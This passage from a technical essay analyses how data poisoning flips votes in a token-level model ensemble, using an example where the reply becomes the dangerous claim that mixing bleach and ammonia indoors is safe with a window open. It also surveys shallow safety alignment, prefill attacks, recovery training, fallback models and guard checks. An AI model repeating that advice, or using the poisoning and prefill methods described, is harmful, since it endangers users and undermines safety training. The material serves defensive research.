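If the poisoned example is in the shard of a member that voted for "not", the attacker can make that member vote for "safe" instead, and "safe" wins by 9 to 8. The table compares the two runs from this point on. The radii assume that the chosen token wins ties.

| Position | Clean run | Lead in votes | Stability radius | Attacked run | Votes from the 19 untouched members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
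| 7 | not | 1 | 1 | safe | 8 |
| 8 | safe | 20 | 11 | if | 13 |
| 9 | . | 16 | 9 | you | 18 |
| 10 | They | 9 | 5 | open | 15 |

The clean reply goes on to warn about the gas, while the attacked reply becomes "Mixing bleach and ammonia indoors is safe if you open a window." After position 7, the corrupted member can vote like the others, because the untouched members complete the bad advice themselves, including some that had voted for "not" one step earlier. Each of them predicts what usually follows the text so far, and a condition often follows "is safe".

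The radius of 11 at position 8 applies only after "is not", so it gives no protection in the attacked run. A developer would have to run the members again on the altered prefix to find out how hard it is to change the token after "is safe", and a high radius there would only mean that the ensemble's mistaken continuation is hard to change.

The attacker can't hide the weak vote, though, because each flip shifts a lead by at most two votes. A token that wins only because of k flips therefore never leads by more than 2k votes. Here the lead at position 7 is one vote in both runs, and the developer can see that this is too small to certify.

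### Unchanged text and harmless text

A stability certificate guarantees only that poisoning did not alter the text. If all 20 members had voted for "safe" at position 7, the token would have a radius of 11, the highest possible, but the advice would be just as dangerous. The error may come from the clean data, or every member may have inherited it from the base model. Kalai and colleagues state the same limit for consensus sampling. If all the models produce unsafe outputs for a prompt, so does the combination.

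Harmless training data can also weaken every member's refusals in the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned it on ordinary summaries of conversations. Its rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. An ensemble trained on 20 shards of similar data could lose many of its refusals without any attacker, and its members might agree closely on the harmful replies. When Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's, the rate of harmful answers rose only to 3.2%.

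A validity certificate for a string has a different gap, because it covers only one sequence of tokens and the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. The word "ammonia" could be divided in 64 ways, counting the whole word as one, if the vocabulary contained every possible fragment. A corrupted member could vote for an unusual fragment, and the honest members would probably complete the word. Each division counts as a separate string, so the word is only as well protected as the division that is easiest to produce.

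A developer who only wants to keep one exact wording out of the output doesn't need a certificate, because a filter that searches the finished text will find that wording however it is split into tokens and however many training examples were poisoned. Neither the filter nor the certificate would stop "harmless with the window open", or a reply that begins "Yes, many people do this".

The two pieces of cleaning advice in Ghitu and Wicker's paper show how late in a text the harm can come. The safe version begins "You should clean the surface using a combination of bleach and water". Changing its twelfth word from "water" to "ammonia" would make it as dangerous as the other version. If each word were one token, a certified horizon of eight tokens, about the best average anyone has measured, would end at "combination", four words before the change.

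Ghitu and Wicker measure first-token robustness because many attacks work by turning the first word of a refusal into agreement. They call this robustness necessary but insufficient. But it isn't necessary for the cleaning advice, because the dangerous version starts with "To", which is harmless by itself.

### Whether honest members turn back

In the attacked run, 11 untouched members had voted for a warning and then had to continue a sentence with the opposite meaning. If enough of them voted to return to the warning, the reply could still end safely. An outvoted member is in the same position as a model whose reply someone else has begun. Researchers have studied that situation in detail, mostly with requests that a model should refuse.

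Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text in 42% of cases when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57% when the first 40 were. A safe opening likewise makes a safe continuation more likely. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". Certifying six tokens therefore gives much more protection at the start of a refusal than at the start of the bleach reply, where the decisive word comes seventh.

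Qi and colleagues attribute this to what models see in training. People who write example replies almost never start a harmful answer and then refuse. A model trained on its own replies rarely produces such text either, once it has learned to open with a refusal.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason for shallow safety. A training step changes a prediction less when the model is already confident of the right token. After "I cannot", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so the later tokens contribute little to training. Their proof idealises this by assuming that the model is almost certain of the later tokens. In the two models they measured, the average probability settled at around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow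 safety to a training signal concentrated on early tokens.

The usual repair is to train the model on artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. Qi and colleagues mixed 256 of these with ordinary instructions, and the rate of harmful continuations after 40 tokens fell from 57% to 4.5%. Lyu and colleagues then tested harmful passages that come later, after the model has begun to refuse. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully after passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

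| Further training | Passage at the start of the reply | Passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75%, 84% | 77%, 86% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 4%, 21% | 18%, 34% |
| Recovery from harmful passages at any position | 7%, 21% | 3%, 6% |

Learning to recover from harmful text at the start of a response only partly helped the model recover later in the response. For the training in the last row, Lyu and colleagues try 32 random positions in each refusal, find the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful passage, and train the model to return to the refusal from there.

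Long passages are harder to recover from. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested replies that already contained up to 2,500 harmful tokens. After 500 tokens, a Gemma-2 model with recovery training refused to continue 47–61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. Further training can also undo this recovery training. After only 50 steps on ordinary instructions, the refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Every member of an ensemble is fine-tuned after the base model's safety training, so a developer can't assume that recovery training given to the base model will still work afterwards.

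Training methods may be improving. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces training in stages and measures how strongly a model suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training and 9.0 with staged training. But *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that all 50 open-weight models tested were vulnerable to harmful openings, and that larger models were generally no more robust.

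It is less clear whether information about the danger disappears from the model's internal state or remains there without changing the reply. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) found that harmful and safe requests look different inside a model before the reply starts, and become nearly indistinguishable after a compliant opening. However, its classifier had learned the difference from the model's state at the start, so it could have missed information that remained in another form. Zhang and colleagues found such information by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a reply and reading the model's internal state at that point. A simple classifier could then separate harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy.

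A study of ordinary preferences may be a closer match for the bleach question, since that question isn't one a model should refuse. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. They inserted text favouring the other answer into the model's own turn. When the inserted text was reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved back from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases. In a separate test on altered conversations, models asked only to continue almost never remarked that an earlier turn was not theirs. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models more likely to recognise it as foreign when asked, but had little consistent effect on whether they went along with it. Members fine-tuned from one base model probably write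 in similar styles, so an outvoted member would have few stylistic clues that the text was not its own.

If the 11 members that voted for a warning tried to correct the mistake at the same rate, about five would do so, leaving up to 15 votes for continuing it. Voting at every token can therefore suppress a correction that a single model would make half the time. The members trying to correct the mistake would also need to choose the same word at the same position. However, the experiments gave the model at least several tokens of foreign text, and often hundreds, whereas a single narrow vote gives the attacker one token. Nobody seems to have measured how often an ensemble returns to the right answer after one changed word.

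### Stopping or handing over

The simplest response is to stop where the horizon ends. For a budget of one poisoned example, the system would output only tokens that led by at least three votes, so it would stop after "Mixing bleach and ammonia indoors is", with or without the attack.

Under this rule, the attacked system can output only the beginning of the text that the clean ensemble would have written, because the clean ensemble would have chosen every certified token too. The attacker can still influence where the output stops, since flipping one vote can cut a lead of four to two. A lead of 4k + 1, or five votes here, is enough to prevent this.

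Stopping early can cause harm by cutting off a qualification, for example if "Take two tablets, but never with alcohol" ends at the comma. The system should probably discard unfinished sentences. In the bleach example, that would leave the user with no answer. At the horizons measured so far, most long replies would end within a sentence or so.

Instead of stopping, the system can hand over to a trusted model that the attacker could not influence, much as RobustRAG can when a margin falls below its threshold. In the example, the trusted model receives six certified tokens and, if it knows about the gas, continues with "not safe". If it then writes the rest of the reply, the attacker can affect only where the hand-over happens. With greedy decoding, there is one possible reply for each hand-over position, so a developer could generate and read them all for an important prompt. If the ensemble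 resumes after each narrow vote, the attacker may get a choice at each of these votes, which multiplies the number of possible replies.

Using the trusted model lowers quality, because it lacks what the members learned from fine-tuning. With horizons of a few tokens, it would write most of every long reply, and the fine-tuning would have little effect.

*CleanGen* (2024) keeps more of the original model's text. A possibly backdoored model proposes tokens, and a less capable reference model computes probabilities for them. If the proposing model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, the reference model's choice replaces it. In the bleach example, this would remove "safe" only if the reference model gave the word a low probability after "is", where "safe" is common. *CleanGen* reports that the method still works when the reference model has a backdoor too, presumably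 because two models rarely react to the same trigger in the same way.

A fallback model can be free of poison and still be unsafe. The obvious choice for an ensemble is its members' own base model, but the two base models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of harmful requests. A fallback with a known error also makes the attacker's task easier. Suppose "not" had led by four votes and the fallback wrongly predicted "safe". One poisoned example couldn't have reversed the vote, but it could have cut the lead to two, triggering the hand-over and letting the fallback output "safe". The hand-over also has to come before the decisive word, because a model that takes over after "is safe" may continue from those words.

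Safety-trained models can serve as fallbacks. *claude fable 5*, a text copy of Anthropic's system card for that model, mentions a safeguard related to frontier AI development that triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

Another option is to remove suspect members and let the others continue. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies consensus sampling to do this. The modified procedure tracks how readily it accepts responses, reduces the weight of suspicious models and excludes those it identifies as unsafe for a task. In the bleach example, the corrupted member would be hard to single out because eight honest members made the same choice.

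### Certifying the decisive words

Many narrow votes are harmless, so a developer might accept those and require certificates only for words that decide the meaning. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate this with an assistant that prepares a payment. The display shows how many poisoned examples it would take to change the important details. It marks weakly protected details in red, as it would the seventh word of the bleach reply, so that the user can check them by hand.

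Tool calls suit this approach because their format fixes where the account number and the amount go. Even in a tool call, one detail can span several tokens. Ghitu and Wicker estimate that the quantities "2.2g" and "2.3g" probably take four tokens each, all of which would need a certificate. In ordinary prose, someone has to work out which words are decisive. A search for negations would find "not" in the clean reply but nothing in the attacked one.

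A certificate for a decisive span also depends on everything before it. Suppose all 20 members would copy the account number correctly, so each of its tokens has a radius of 11, but the tool name earlier in the request has a radius of 2. Two poisoned examples could then change the tool name, and the members would vote on the account number after a different prefix. The account number is therefore certified against only one poisoned example, unless the developer also checks what the ensemble would write after the other tool name.

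Putting the decision first avoids this problem. If the bleach reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No", the members that voted for "not" and "dangerous" would presumably all vote for "No". It would then win by 12 to 8 and withstand one poisoned example. A run-off at position 7 could combine the same votes. If the three members that voted for "dangerous" rank "not" above "safe", the radius rises from 1 to 3. Either change requires far fewer resources than handing the reply to another model, but it works only because most members were right.

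*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a single model to write an assessment, then a token that states its decision, and then the reply. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. A certified decision should therefore partly protect the reply, but the reply could still contradict it. In an ensemble, an assessment written before the decision would also need certificates, because it would be part of the prefix. The decision would be easier to certify if it came first.

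### Checking the finished reply

A checker that reads the finished reply can catch a mistake however it arose, including one that the clean ensemble would have made. In the example, the checker would have to recognise that opening a window doesn't make the mixture safe. Guard models, which developers train to detect harmful content, might not flag a dangerous household tip that is politely worded.

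Zhang and colleagues tested several guard models on openly harmful replies of 500 tokens. Depending on the set of requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 91–95% of the replies and Granite Guardian caught 96–100%. On harmless material, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 13% of cases on a set of exam questions, and Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 9% on a set of prompts with alarming words. The classifier that reads the model's state at an inserted marker caught at least 99.7% of the harmful replies and flagged less than 2% of each harmless set.

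Checking only the finished reply delays the answer, while checking every 25 or 100 tokens may let a few harmful words reach the user before a check catches them. For a reply of 10,000 tokens, each check took nearly half a second with a guard model and about 25 milliseconds with the marker method. The marker method is harder to use with an ensemble, because it has to read 20 internal states and the attacker may control some of them.

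The marker can also prompt a model to write a refusal. Zhang and colleagues inserted it at intervals, let the model write up to 20 tokens as if starting a new reply, and stopped the original reply if those tokens contained a refusal. Without this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With it, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

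An ensemble could do something similar by asking its members, in a fresh turn, to vote "Yes" or "No" on whether the reply so far is correct. If the members in the bleach example returned to their original views, 11 untouched members would vote "No", and the other eight would vote "Yes" along with the corrupted member. The two-vote lead for "No" is too small to certify against one poisoned example, but a cautious developer could withhold any reply unless "Yes" wins by at least three votes. The check would then often block replies on which untouched members disagree, even when those replies are correct.

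Some harmful outputs would pass any check of this kind. Kalai and colleagues point out that a long program can contain a security flaw that no inspection can reveal, even with the help of a far more capable AI system. Consensus sampling does not depend on inspection, so it would rarely output a flawed program that only the corrupted model was likely to write.
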